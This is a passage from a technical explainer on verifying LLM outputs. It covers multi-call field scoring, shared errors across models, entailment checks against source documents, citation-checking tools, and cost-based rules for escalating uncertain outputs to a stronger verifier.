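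Separate calls work better, but the verifier must read the whole document again for every field. One Cleanlab customer with more than 50 fields per document ran into its provider's limit on token use.

CONSTRUCT makes five calls, however many fields there are. The calls run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest, and a time limit drops any that take too long. They use three kinds of prompt:

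- The first kind asks how likely the whole output is to be correct.
- The second asks for a score for every field.
- The third asks for a list of suspicious fields and then an overall score. Listed fields get 0.1 and the others get 0.9.

A field's final score is the average of its scores from the second and third kinds of prompt. For the document as a whole, CONSTRUCT first combines the field scores from each call of the second kind with a harmonic mean:

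S = n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

If one call had returned the four invoice scores above, their ordinary average would be 0.54, but their harmonic mean would be 0.10. The harmonic mean suits a document that is wrong if any field is wrong. CONSTRUCT then averages the harmonic mean with the overall scores from the other calls. The invoice's final score is 0.18.

Documents with many fields need a standard this strict. On a dataset of personal details with 56 categories, GPT-5 filled in 97.9% of fields correctly but got only 46% of documents entirely right. If errors were independent, about 30% of documents would be entirely right.

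Goh and Mueller tested outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four datasets. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole documents in every case, and it beat both separate calls and a single call at finding wrong fields. The company behind CONSTRUCT produced these results on a benchmark it built because existing ones contained so many wrong answers. It corrected two public datasets and wrote the documents or tables for the other two.

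These results don't fit their hope that people will need to review only 1% to 5% of documents. Even in the best result, Gemini 3 Pro on data tables, 23% of documents still had an error. Reviewing 5% of all documents would cover at most about a fifth of the faulty ones. Customers with simpler documents may do better.

The verifier in all these tests was GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-5. It could find GPT-5's mistakes partly because it had the document. Without a document, the verifier has to rely on its own knowledge.

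### How often a model repeats its mistakes

Without a document to check against, the hardest errors to find are those the generator makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how common these errors are using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. As part of a university course, 53 people collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

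GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so about 70% of its errors occurred at high agreement. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed with each other less often and were slightly more accurate. Letting the smaller model reason step by step cut its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. Models that reason at length may therefore do better than GPT-4.1 did, but Ding didn't test this.

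Repeated errors are less common on some tasks. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports that on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, all samples agreed in meaning for 39% of hallucinated answers.

### Calling the second model only when the first is unsure

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested whether a better formula could extract more information from one model's repeated answers. They trained a neural network on the entailment scores between all pairs of answers to estimate the limit of what any formula could achieve. The best existing formulas already came close to this limit. Giving the network answers from a second model as well raised the limit, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

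Running a second model on every question can cost more than the generator itself, so Xue and colleagues call it only for unclear cases:

1. Sample ten answers from the generator and calculate how much they disagree, using the graph-degree score.
2. Accept the answer if disagreement is below a lower threshold, and reject it if disagreement is above an upper one.
3. In between, sample ten answers from the second model and compare each with each of the generator's.
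4. Accept the answer if the disagreement between the two models is below a third threshold.

In the earlier example, the generator answered Melbourne three times, and Canberra and Sydney once each. The disagreement among these answers is 0.56, which falls between the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7, so the check treats the case as unclear and calls the second model. If the second model answers Melbourne all five times, 15 of the 25 pairs match and the disagreement between the models is 0.40. With a third threshold of 0.5, the check would accept this. Like the graph-degree score, this result doesn't depend on which answer the user received, so the user should also compare that answer with the most common one.

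Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of open models on short questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They used 400 labelled questions to choose the thresholds and another 400 for testing. The table shows what share of questions had to go to the second model, Llama-3-70B, to keep a given part of the improvement.

| Dataset | AUROC gain from always calling the second model | Calls needed for 70% of the gain | For 80% | For 95% |
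|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10 points | 48.5% | 62.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 10 points | 43.0% | 53.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 7 points | 39.5% | 52.0% | 72.0% |

A customer who wants to keep 95% of the gain can skip only 13.5% to 28% of the calls to the second model. Cutting the calls roughly in half keeps between 70% and 80% of the gain. The money saved depends on the models' sizes or prices. If the second model costs ten times as much as the generator, calling it for half the questions still adds five times the generator's cost.

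The design also misses errors that the generator repeats every time, because it accepts unanimous answers without calling the second model. In Ding's data, a rule that accepted answers with 80% agreement would have let through about 70% of GPT-4.1's errors. To catch repeated errors, a customer has to send at least some unanimous answers to the second model, which reduces the saving.

The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024, and no rerun with current ones seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence is a small comparison by Ding, in which GPT and Claude models shared confident errors. In the two smaller model tiers, models from the two families chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Calling a second model would not have caught those errors.

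### Using another model's probabilities

A second model can also help choose between candidate answers without writing any of its own. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* with a method called ReFeri. Prompts often include a few worked examples, which are questions from the same task with known answers, to show the generator what to do. ReFeri uses these examples again to score the candidate answers.

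For each candidate, the second model calculates two quantities. The *forward score* is the log probability of the candidate, given the question and the worked examples. The *backward score* is how much seeing the candidate raises the log probability of the examples' known answers. ReFeri subtracts the second from the first:

score = log P(candidate | examples) − [log P(examples | candidate) − log P(examples)]

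"Candidate" means the new question together with its proposed answer. The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, and with perfect probabilities it would give the candidate's log probability. A real model's estimates are imperfect, and Lee and colleagues found that estimating the parts separately was more reliable. The full method also combines this result with a direct estimate of the candidate's probability.

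ReFeri subtracts the backward score, penalising an answer for helping to predict correct answers, because a candidate can copy the wording and structure of the examples without solving the new question. Copying raises both the forward and backward scores. Suppose candidate A has a forward score of −10 and a backward score of 1, and candidate B has −9 and 3. B has the higher forward score, but ReFeri gives A −11 and B −12, so it picks A.

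Lee and colleagues tested this by pasting a worked answer in front of an incorrect candidate. The accuracy of selecting by the forward score alone fell from 45.3% to 33.3%, while ReFeri stayed at about 47.5%. The penalty matters less on ordinary answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 33.5% on GPQA and lowered it from 76.9% to 76.5% on a test about assigning people to teams.

ReFeri needs the probability of existing text, namely the candidate and the known answers. APIs that return token probabilities usually do so only for text their own model has just written, so the second model has to be one the customer can run, such as a small Llama model. One with 1 billion parameters kept most of the benefit. ReFeri is still a black-box check because the generator only has to supply text.

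Over seven tasks and three generators, ReFeri picked correct answers 4.8% more often than random choice among five candidates. Majority voting does about as well when answers are short enough to count. With GPT-4o, ReFeri reached 71.1% and voting 70.7%, but with GPT-4o mini, voting scored higher, at 64.2% to ReFeri's 63.4%. ReFeri is more useful for headlines or program code, where no two candidates are identical and voting is impossible. But it always picks one of the five candidates, even if all are wrong, so a user who needs to reject bad answers needs another check.

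### How independent two models' errors are

Two checkers are worth much more than one only if they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the share of false claims that both accept:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' false acceptance rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and the user trusts a claim only if both accept it. The last column shows how many of the better model's errors the other would expose.

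| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in the models' text answers. With that correlation, the second model in the example cuts the false acceptance rate from 5% to 2.1%. If the errors were independent, the rate would fall to 0.5%.

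Choosing a second model from a different company, as is often suggested, may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claim. When Gorbett and colleagues tried this with classifiers that read the models' activations, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly. These are white-box results, so they only suggest what would happen with text, but they are still a reason to choose a second model for its accuracy rather than just for being different.

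Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without labels. The checker gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. If both accept only the false one, the test can't distinguish this from a correct answer, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

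Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence implied another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

For two models, the same formula gives 1.44 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

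Stronger models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to do so. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Faulty reference answers or automatic grading could explain some of these failures. Models can also give different wrong answers to the same problem, in which case comparing them would reveal the error.

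On multiple-choice questions, different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but identifying which one would take information beyond the votes, such as the text of the law.

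## Checking claims against sources with small models and rules

Many outputs can be checked against an available source. A summary can be compared with the original document, a retrieval system's answer with the passages it found, and a citation with a catalogue record. This takes much less knowledge than checking from memory, so a small model or a few lines of code can often do it.

### From passages to a verdict

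An entailment model can compare a claim with a source in the same way that it compares two answers:

1. Cut the source into passages short enough for the model to read.
2. Split the output into sentences or claims.
3. Pair every claim with every passage, and have the model estimate the probability that the passage implies the claim.
4. Keep each claim's highest score, because one supporting passage is enough.
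5. Combine the claims' scores into one score for the output.

Suppose a patient's notes have three passages. Passage A records pneumonia, treated with amoxicillin for five days. Passage B lists apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, and passage C is a request for a kidney function test in one week. A summary of the notes gets everything right except the apixaban dose. The scores in this example are invented.

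| Claim in the summary | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had pneumonia | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Amoxicillin for five days | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Kidney function test in one week | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The four highest scores average 0.74, and the lowest of them is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, averaging would accept the summary, while taking the lowest score would reject it. Averaging is less likely to catch a single error as the text gets longer. With 19 correct claims scoring 0.97 and the same wrong dose, the average would be 0.92.

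Taking the lowest score has the opposite weakness, because a true claim may score low when its evidence is split between two passages, and then the whole summary fails. A hospital could instead show the physician the lowest-scoring claims next to the passages that came closest to supporting them.

Wrong numbers are a common error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports 59 expert-confirmed errors in answers about European heart guidelines. Of these, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and only six were made-up attributions.

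### What a laptop can do

In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested low-compute detectors on an ordinary laptop, without the graphics processor (GPU) that usually runs language models. They used HaluEval, a dataset of correct and faulty answers, dialogue replies and summaries, in which ChatGPT wrote the faulty ones. For each of the three tasks, they set the detectors' thresholds on 1,000 examples and tested on another 2,000.

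ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the source and the output share in the same order. Embedding similarity compares the two texts as wholes, and BERTScore compares them word by word using contextual embeddings. The entailment model has 184 million parameters. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries | Outputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
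| ROUGE-L | 81.7 | 61.2 | 56.3 | 900 |
| Embedding similarity | 73.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 58 |
| BERTScore | 82.1 | 63.7 | 46.9 | 62 |
| Entailment | 79.5 | 71.3 | 56.7 | 3.9 |
| Entailment and embedding similarity | 87.3 | 74.9 | 57.4 | 3.7 |

The good results for ROUGE-L and BERTScore on question answering are misleading, and the entailment row is a safer guide. Both methods count high overlap with the source as a sign of error, because ChatGPT's faulty answers tended to reuse more of the source's wording than the correct ones. A customer can't count on that pattern in real outputs. The combined method has the same problem, since embedding similarity makes up 60% of its question-answering score.

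Even the entailment model made some simple mistakes. It gave low scores to very short correct answers, such as "two", and accepted the fluent but false statement that the company Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama.

Every method performed close to chance on summaries. The entailment model was initially given only the first 800 characters of each document, while the median document was 3,458 characters long. Increasing the limit to 1,600 characters raised the AUROC from 56.7% to 62.9%, but at 3,200 characters it fell to 57.7% because most inputs were then longer than the model was configured for.

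Cutting the documents into passages worked better. Faujdar and Kadvani paired each sentence of a summary with each passage and kept the highest score for each sentence. Averaging these scores gave an AUROC of 68.3%, and taking the lowest gave 63.3%. Pairing every sentence with every passage needed about 20 times as many comparisons, which would take roughly five seconds per summary at the speed in the table.

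Averaging the sentence scores worked better than taking the lowest one, even though many of the faulty summaries had only one altered fact. The likely reason is that the model also gave low scores to many true sentences, so the lowest score often belonged to a true sentence. Taking the lowest score is useful only with an entailment model that rarely rejects true claims.

### Rejecting a response for one bad claim

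HallDetect, a method that Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe, applies the strict rule. A small open language model first copies up to ten claims from the response. The prompt tells it to copy them exactly, so that it doesn't correct an error before the check can find it. A program then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages of different lengths. An entailment model compares each claim with every passage, and

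claim score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different passages. If any claim scores 0 or less, HallDetect flags the response. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the n claim scores (the nth root of their product) and flags the response if the mean is 0.5 or less.

In an example from Oukelmoun and colleagues, a news article reports that a city council approved a transit plan, which the mayor supported and one council member opposed. The summary makes three claims:

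| Claim | Entailment | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| The mayor opposed it | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The claim about the mayor is enough on its own to flag the summary. The article doesn't mention parking, and the parking claim's score is negative only because one small probability exceeds another. If the two probabilities were swapped, the claim would score 0.15. In a response with nine other claims at 0.89, the geometric mean would be 0.74, and the invented claim about parking would pass.

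On summaries of news articles, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the faulty ones, depending on which language model extracted the claims, and 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were faulty. When the same entailment model was given the whole article and summary at once, it caught only 52% of the faulty summaries, but 83% of its flags were right. On summaries of dialogue, HallDetect's best version caught 94% of the faulty ones, but only 22% of its flags were right.

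Oukelmoun and colleagues trace many of the false alarms to pronouns. When a passage begins with "she" and the name is in the previous passage, the entailment model can wrongly report a contradiction. HallDetect also checks at most ten claims, so it would leave 13 unchecked in a typical reply with 23.

### Small checkers trained for the job

General entailment models were trained mostly on pairs of short sentences. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained small models specifically to check sentences against documents. Customers can use these models without doing any training themselves.

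To make training examples, Tang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 split a one-sentence claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving out one of the sentences produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. Training on these examples taught the models to check every fact in a claim and to combine evidence from different places.

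The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of test sets with human labels, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Small checkers have since kept up with general models. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a checker with 1 billion parameters, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, on a version of the benchmark with one more test set. By November 2026 the leading published systems were "decision models", which return a choice and its probability without writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best of them has 27 billion parameters and scores 79.5%, while a version with 9 billion scores 77.8%.

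Two models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 claims from the benchmark to Jev, a commercial decision model, and to GPT-6 Astra. The false rejection rates in the table are calculated from their other figures.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
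| False acceptance rate | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| False rejection rate | 18% | 27% |

Astra is the better choice for a hospital worried about wrong doses, provided the hospital can recheck more correct claims. Astra ran at low reasoning effort here, but high effort cut its false acceptance rate only to 13.1%. The gap in false acceptance is clearer than any gap in balanced accuracy. The true difference in balanced accuracy could be about five points either way, so the sample is too small to show that the two models are equally accurate.

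How much text the checker judges at once also matters. Hobbs and Hinson looked at long news articles with summaries of several sentences, most of which were right. Two commercial decision models, each judging a whole summary in one reading, caught 21 and 19 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore, which breaks a claim into parts and checks them with several models, caught 33. The errors it caught that one of the decision models missed were mostly single wrong details, such as a time or a quantity.

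Finer checking can also reject more supported claims. GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while one of the decision models accepted 88% on its own. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, report these losses as well as the gains.

Tang and colleagues found little benefit from splitting sentences further into facts. It multiplied the cost by two to four and lowered their best model's accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3%. Checking one sentence at a time is therefore a sensible starting point for a discharge summary.

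### Checking citations

A reference to a published work is easier to check than most claims because catalogues list published works, but made-up references still get through. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, mention an audit that found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database of 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content.

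*HALLMARK* is a benchmark of 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine. The others each contain one of 14 kinds of error, such as a fake identifier, the wrong authors or a title that is one word off. The table gives results for the main tools on 1,119 of the references. The detection rate is the share of bad references that a tool flags (100% minus its false acceptance rate). The false alarm rate is the share of genuine references it flags (its false rejection rate).

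| Tool | Detection | False alarms | Estimated cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | $0.00 |
| bibtex-updater (rules) | 82.0% | 5.1% | $0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | at least $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | $5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | $1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | $0.25 |
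| GPT-5.1 agent with databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | $5.61 |
| GPT-5.1 agent with bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% | $3.42 |
| Sonnet 4.6 agent with bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | $13.25 |

The identifier lookup checks whether a reference's DOI (digital object identifier) leads to a publication record, but not whether the record matches the reference. "Attention Is All You Want" would pass if it carried the DOI of the real paper, "Attention Is All You Need". So would the real title with the wrong authors. The lookup caught 57% of the easiest errors, but only 12% of the medium ones and 9% of the hardest. A missing DOI is weak evidence of an error, since only 46% of the genuine references had one.

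Searching for the title catches more errors, but a failed search is weak evidence because every database is incomplete. Kim and colleagues searched for each reference in three databases and compared different rules for flagging it:

| Flag the reference if | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

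The strictest condition misses citations that give a real paper the wrong authors or venue, because the paper's title is in the databases. The program bibtex-updater also flags references that contradict the record it finds, which lets it detect 82% with few false alarms.

The agents, language models that could make up to five lookups per reference, tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. In runs from the same period, Sonnet's false alarm rate rose from 12.7% without tools to 43.1% as an agent. (The 16.1% in the table is from a later run.) An agent can make the same mistake when a database is offline, if it treats the failed lookup as "no record found".

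Kim and colleagues describe language models as roughly 100 times more expensive than rule-based tools, and agents as two to five times more expensive still. But even the most expensive agent would check a list of 50 references for about 66 cents, so the reviewer's time matters more. If 20 of 1,000 references are bad, bibtex-updater would flag about 16 of them along with 50 genuine ones. Sonnet without tools would flag 18 bad and 158 genuine references. The GPT-5.1 agent with databases would flag 19 bad and 468 genuine references, so finding three more bad ones than bibtex-updater would mean looking up over 400 more genuine ones.

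These figures probably overstate bibtex-updater's performance, because Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark. On 341 references that ChatGPT produced for an earlier study, it detected 93% of the bad ones, with 8% false alarms. It caught every wholly invented reference but only three of the 12 with the wrong authors. The GPT-5.1 agent that uses bibtex-updater did better on this set, with 97.5% detection and 4.5% false alarms among the references it judged. Most of the references in the set were journal articles that the databases cover well, so agents may be worth their cost in fields with similar coverage.

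Language models without tools are also unreliable on recent work. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of the older papers in the main test.

All of these tools check only whether the reference is accurate. A correctly cited paper may still not support the sentence that cites it, and checking this requires testing whether the paper's text entails the sentence.

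### Recomputing totals, running code and validating formats

A program can catch some errors without a model, by working out the right answer or showing that the given one is impossible. Goh and Mueller's method used five model calls on an invoice with two errors, a date of February 31 and an amount of 1530.50 instead of 1,530.00.

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value each one needs. Validating the output against it catches missing fields and text where a number belongs. A schema that includes a calendar check would also reject February 31. But it would accept an incorrect invoice total of 1530.50, because that is a valid number. To catch that error, a program could compare the total with the sum of the invoice's line items or search the invoice for the extracted amount.

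One way to check code is to run it on inputs with known answers, in an isolated environment so that faulty code can't do damage. For example, a leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by 4 would pass tests on 2023 and 2024 but give the wrong answer for 2100. A failed test shows that the code or the test is wrong, but a pass shows only that the code gives the expected answers for the inputs tested.

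Rules become less reliable when they have to interpret ordinary language. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On the benchmark, it rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, so nearly four in five of its rejections were wrong, possibly because a source can support a number without containing it. For example, a report that 30 of 60 patients recovered supports the claim that 50% did. A hospital could still use such a rule to highlight doses for a physician to compare with the notes, but it shouldn't use the rule to reject summaries automatically.

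### When the source is wrong or incomplete

Oukelmoun and colleagues caution that a good HallDetect score means that the output agrees with the source, not that the output is true. If a cardiologist has lowered the apixaban dose to 2.5 mg but the notes still list 5 mg, an entailment check against the notes will accept the outdated dose and reject the correct one.

In the study of the heart guidelines, the automated verifier flagged 606 statements. Of these, 284 were real errors, 235 were mistakes by the verifier, and 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a source. A better or larger entailment model would not have resolved those 87 without information about which document was authoritative.

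A summary that omits apixaban can also get a perfect score, because the notes may fully support every claim it does contain. To find the omission, a checker has to take claims from the notes and look for them in the summary. Most of the notes don't belong in a short summary, so someone first has to list what must appear, such as every medicine the patient should take at home.

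## Deciding which outputs get the expensive check

A cheap check can score every summary a hospital produces, but physicians have time to examine only some of them closely. Kiyani and colleagues worked out that, if the cheap check's scores are calibrated, the least costly policy is to reject outputs with low scores, accept those with high scores and send the rest to the expensive check. Xue and colleagues' method follows the same pattern, calling a second model only for unclear cases.

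### Where the thresholds come from

Kiyani and colleagues minimise a total cost:

cost = share of outputs escalated + λ₁ × false acceptance rate + λ₂ × false rejection rate

The user chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to express how bad each kind of mistake is. Accepting a wrong output counts as much as λ₁/α₀ escalations, where α₀ is the share of outputs that are wrong. Rejecting a correct output counts as much as λ₂/α₁ escalations, where α₁ is the share that are correct. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, accepting one of them raises the false acceptance rate by 1/200, while one escalation raises the escalated share by only 1/1,000. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 2, accepting a wrong output then counts as much as 2/0.2 = 10 escalations, and rejecting a correct one counts as much as 2/0.8 = 2.5.

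An output with a calibrated score W is wrong with probability 1 − W. The expected cost of each option is then:

- 1 for escalating it;
- (λ₁/α₀)(1 − W) for accepting it;
- (λ₂/α₁)W for rejecting it.

The best policy takes the cheapest option for each output, which costs

min{1, (λ₁/α₀)(1 − W), (λ₂/α₁)W}

Accepting has a lower loss than escalating if W is above 1 − α₀/λ₁, and rejecting does if W is below α₁/λ₂. In the example, the thresholds are 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9 and 0.8/2 = 0.4.

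Suppose the check gives only three different scores:

| Score | Share of outputs | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of escalating | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.60 | 20% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.15 | 10% | 8.5 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |

Out of 1,000 outputs, the strong verifier examines 200 and finds 80 that are wrong. Of the other 800, the user rejects 100, of which 15 are correct, and accepts 700, of which 35 are wrong. Those 35 are 17.5% of all the wrong outputs. Catching them would take 700 escalations, but under the rule they count only as much as 350, so the user leaves them unchecked.

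A user who can't tolerate 35 errors has to raise λ₁. Once λ₁ passes 4, the upper threshold passes 0.95 and the strong verifier has to examine 900 outputs instead of 200. The cheap check gives all 700 high-scoring outputs the same score, so the only way to send just some of them to the strong verifier is to pick them at random.

Deciding how many escalations one mistake is worth is often easier than choosing λ₁. If accepting a wrong dose is as bad as paying for 200 physician reviews, the hospital should accept only summaries that score above 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. This threshold stays the same when the hospital gets a better generator. With λ₁ fixed at 2, by contrast, the threshold would rise from 0.9 to 0.975 if the share of wrong outputs fell from 20% to 5%, because each remaining error would add more to the false acceptance rate.

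If either kind of mistake is only 1.5 times as bad as an escalation, the rule never escalates. Even for an output with a score of 0.5, accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.75 escalations, which is less than the loss from escalating. The user should then accept everything above 0.5 and reject the rest.

### Why calibrated scores can still be useless

If the check gave all 1,000 outputs the same calibrated score of 0.8, accepting them all or rejecting them all would cost an average of 2 per output, so the user would escalate everything at a cost of 1 per output. The three-score check lowers the average cost to 0.59.

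Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property *sharpness*, or how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. They measure it as the average distance between the score and 0.5, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. In their main experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved problems from the MATH benchmark and DeepSeek-Chat rated each solution from 0 to 1.

| MATH difficulty | Correct solutions | Sharpness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
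| Level 2 | 92.2% | 0.467 | 88% |
| Level 3 | 82.7% | 0.448 | 84% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 47.9% | 0.358 | 74% |

Sharpness overstates how useful a check is on easy problems. A check that gave every Level 2 solution a score of 0.922 would have a sharpness of 0.422 without distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that DeepSeek-Chat's scores are less useful on hard problems.

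Sharpness is also meaningless without calibration. A model that states a confidence of 0.95 on nearly every answer looks very sharp, even if most of those answers are wrong.

### Adjusting the thresholds as outputs arrive

In practice, the user seldom knows the share of wrong outputs, and scores that were calibrated last month may not be calibrated for this month's questions. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), doesn't need calibrated scores. The user chooses a target for each error rate, and the algorithm moves the two thresholds to meet it:

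1. Score the output with the cheap check.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, send the output to the strong verifier and follow its verdict.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, accept the output, but send a small random share of such outputs to the strong verifier as an audit. Treat scores below the lower threshold the same way, with rejection as the default.
4. After every verdict from the strong verifier, adjust the thresholds.

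The upper threshold moves only when the strong verifier finds a wrong output. It rises by η(1 − f)/q if that output scored above the threshold and falls by ηf/q otherwise, where f is the target false acceptance rate, η is the step size, and q is the probability that an output with that score goes to the strong verifier. The lower threshold follows a mirror-image rule and moves only when the strong verifier finds a correct output.

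For example, suppose the target is 10%, the step size is 0.01 and 10% of accepted outputs are audited. Of the next 100 wrong outputs, 10 score above the upper threshold and 90 fall between the thresholds. On average, the audits find one of the 10, which raises the upper threshold by 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.09. The strong verifier finds all 90 in the middle, and each lowers the threshold by 0.01 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.001, for a total of 0.09. The changes cancel out because exactly 10% of the wrong outputs scored above the threshold. If more had, the threshold would have risen. Dividing by q accounts for the unaudited outputs, since each audited output represents ten that scored above the threshold.

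Without audits, the strong verifier would never check the outputs that the algorithm accepts. It would find wrong outputs only in the middle, and each of those lowers the upper threshold. The threshold could then only fall, so the algorithm would accept more and more outputs, and the wrong ones among them would go undetected.

In the three-score example, auditing 10% of the 800 outputs that the cheap check decides alone would raise the strong verifier's workload from 200 outputs to 280. Auditing less often saves money but slows learning. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) measured this trade-off for a related method, which certifies when a model's error rate is low enough to act on its answers. Checking a random 10% of 2,000 answers cut verifier calls to 199, but the first certification came after about 705 answers instead of 70.

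### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove a limit on SSV's errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false acceptance rate is no higher than the target plus a slack:

slack = (1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq)

N is the number of wrong outputs so far, and q is now the lowest audit probability. The first term allows for the time the threshold takes to settle. The other two allow for an unlucky choice of outputs to audit. The same formula bounds the false rejection rate when N is the number of correct outputs so far.

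The proof makes no assumptions about the generator, the questions or the quality of the cheap check. If the cheap check gave random scores and both error rate targets were 5%, the thresholds would move apart until about 90% of outputs went to the strong verifier. The user would save very little, but the error rates would still end up near 5%.

The slack is large until the algorithm has processed many wrong outputs. The table uses a step size of 0.05, an audit rate of 10% and a probability of 95%. The last column assumes that 5% of the generator's outputs are wrong.

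| Wrong outputs so far | Slack, in percentage points | Total outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 148 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 2,000,000 |

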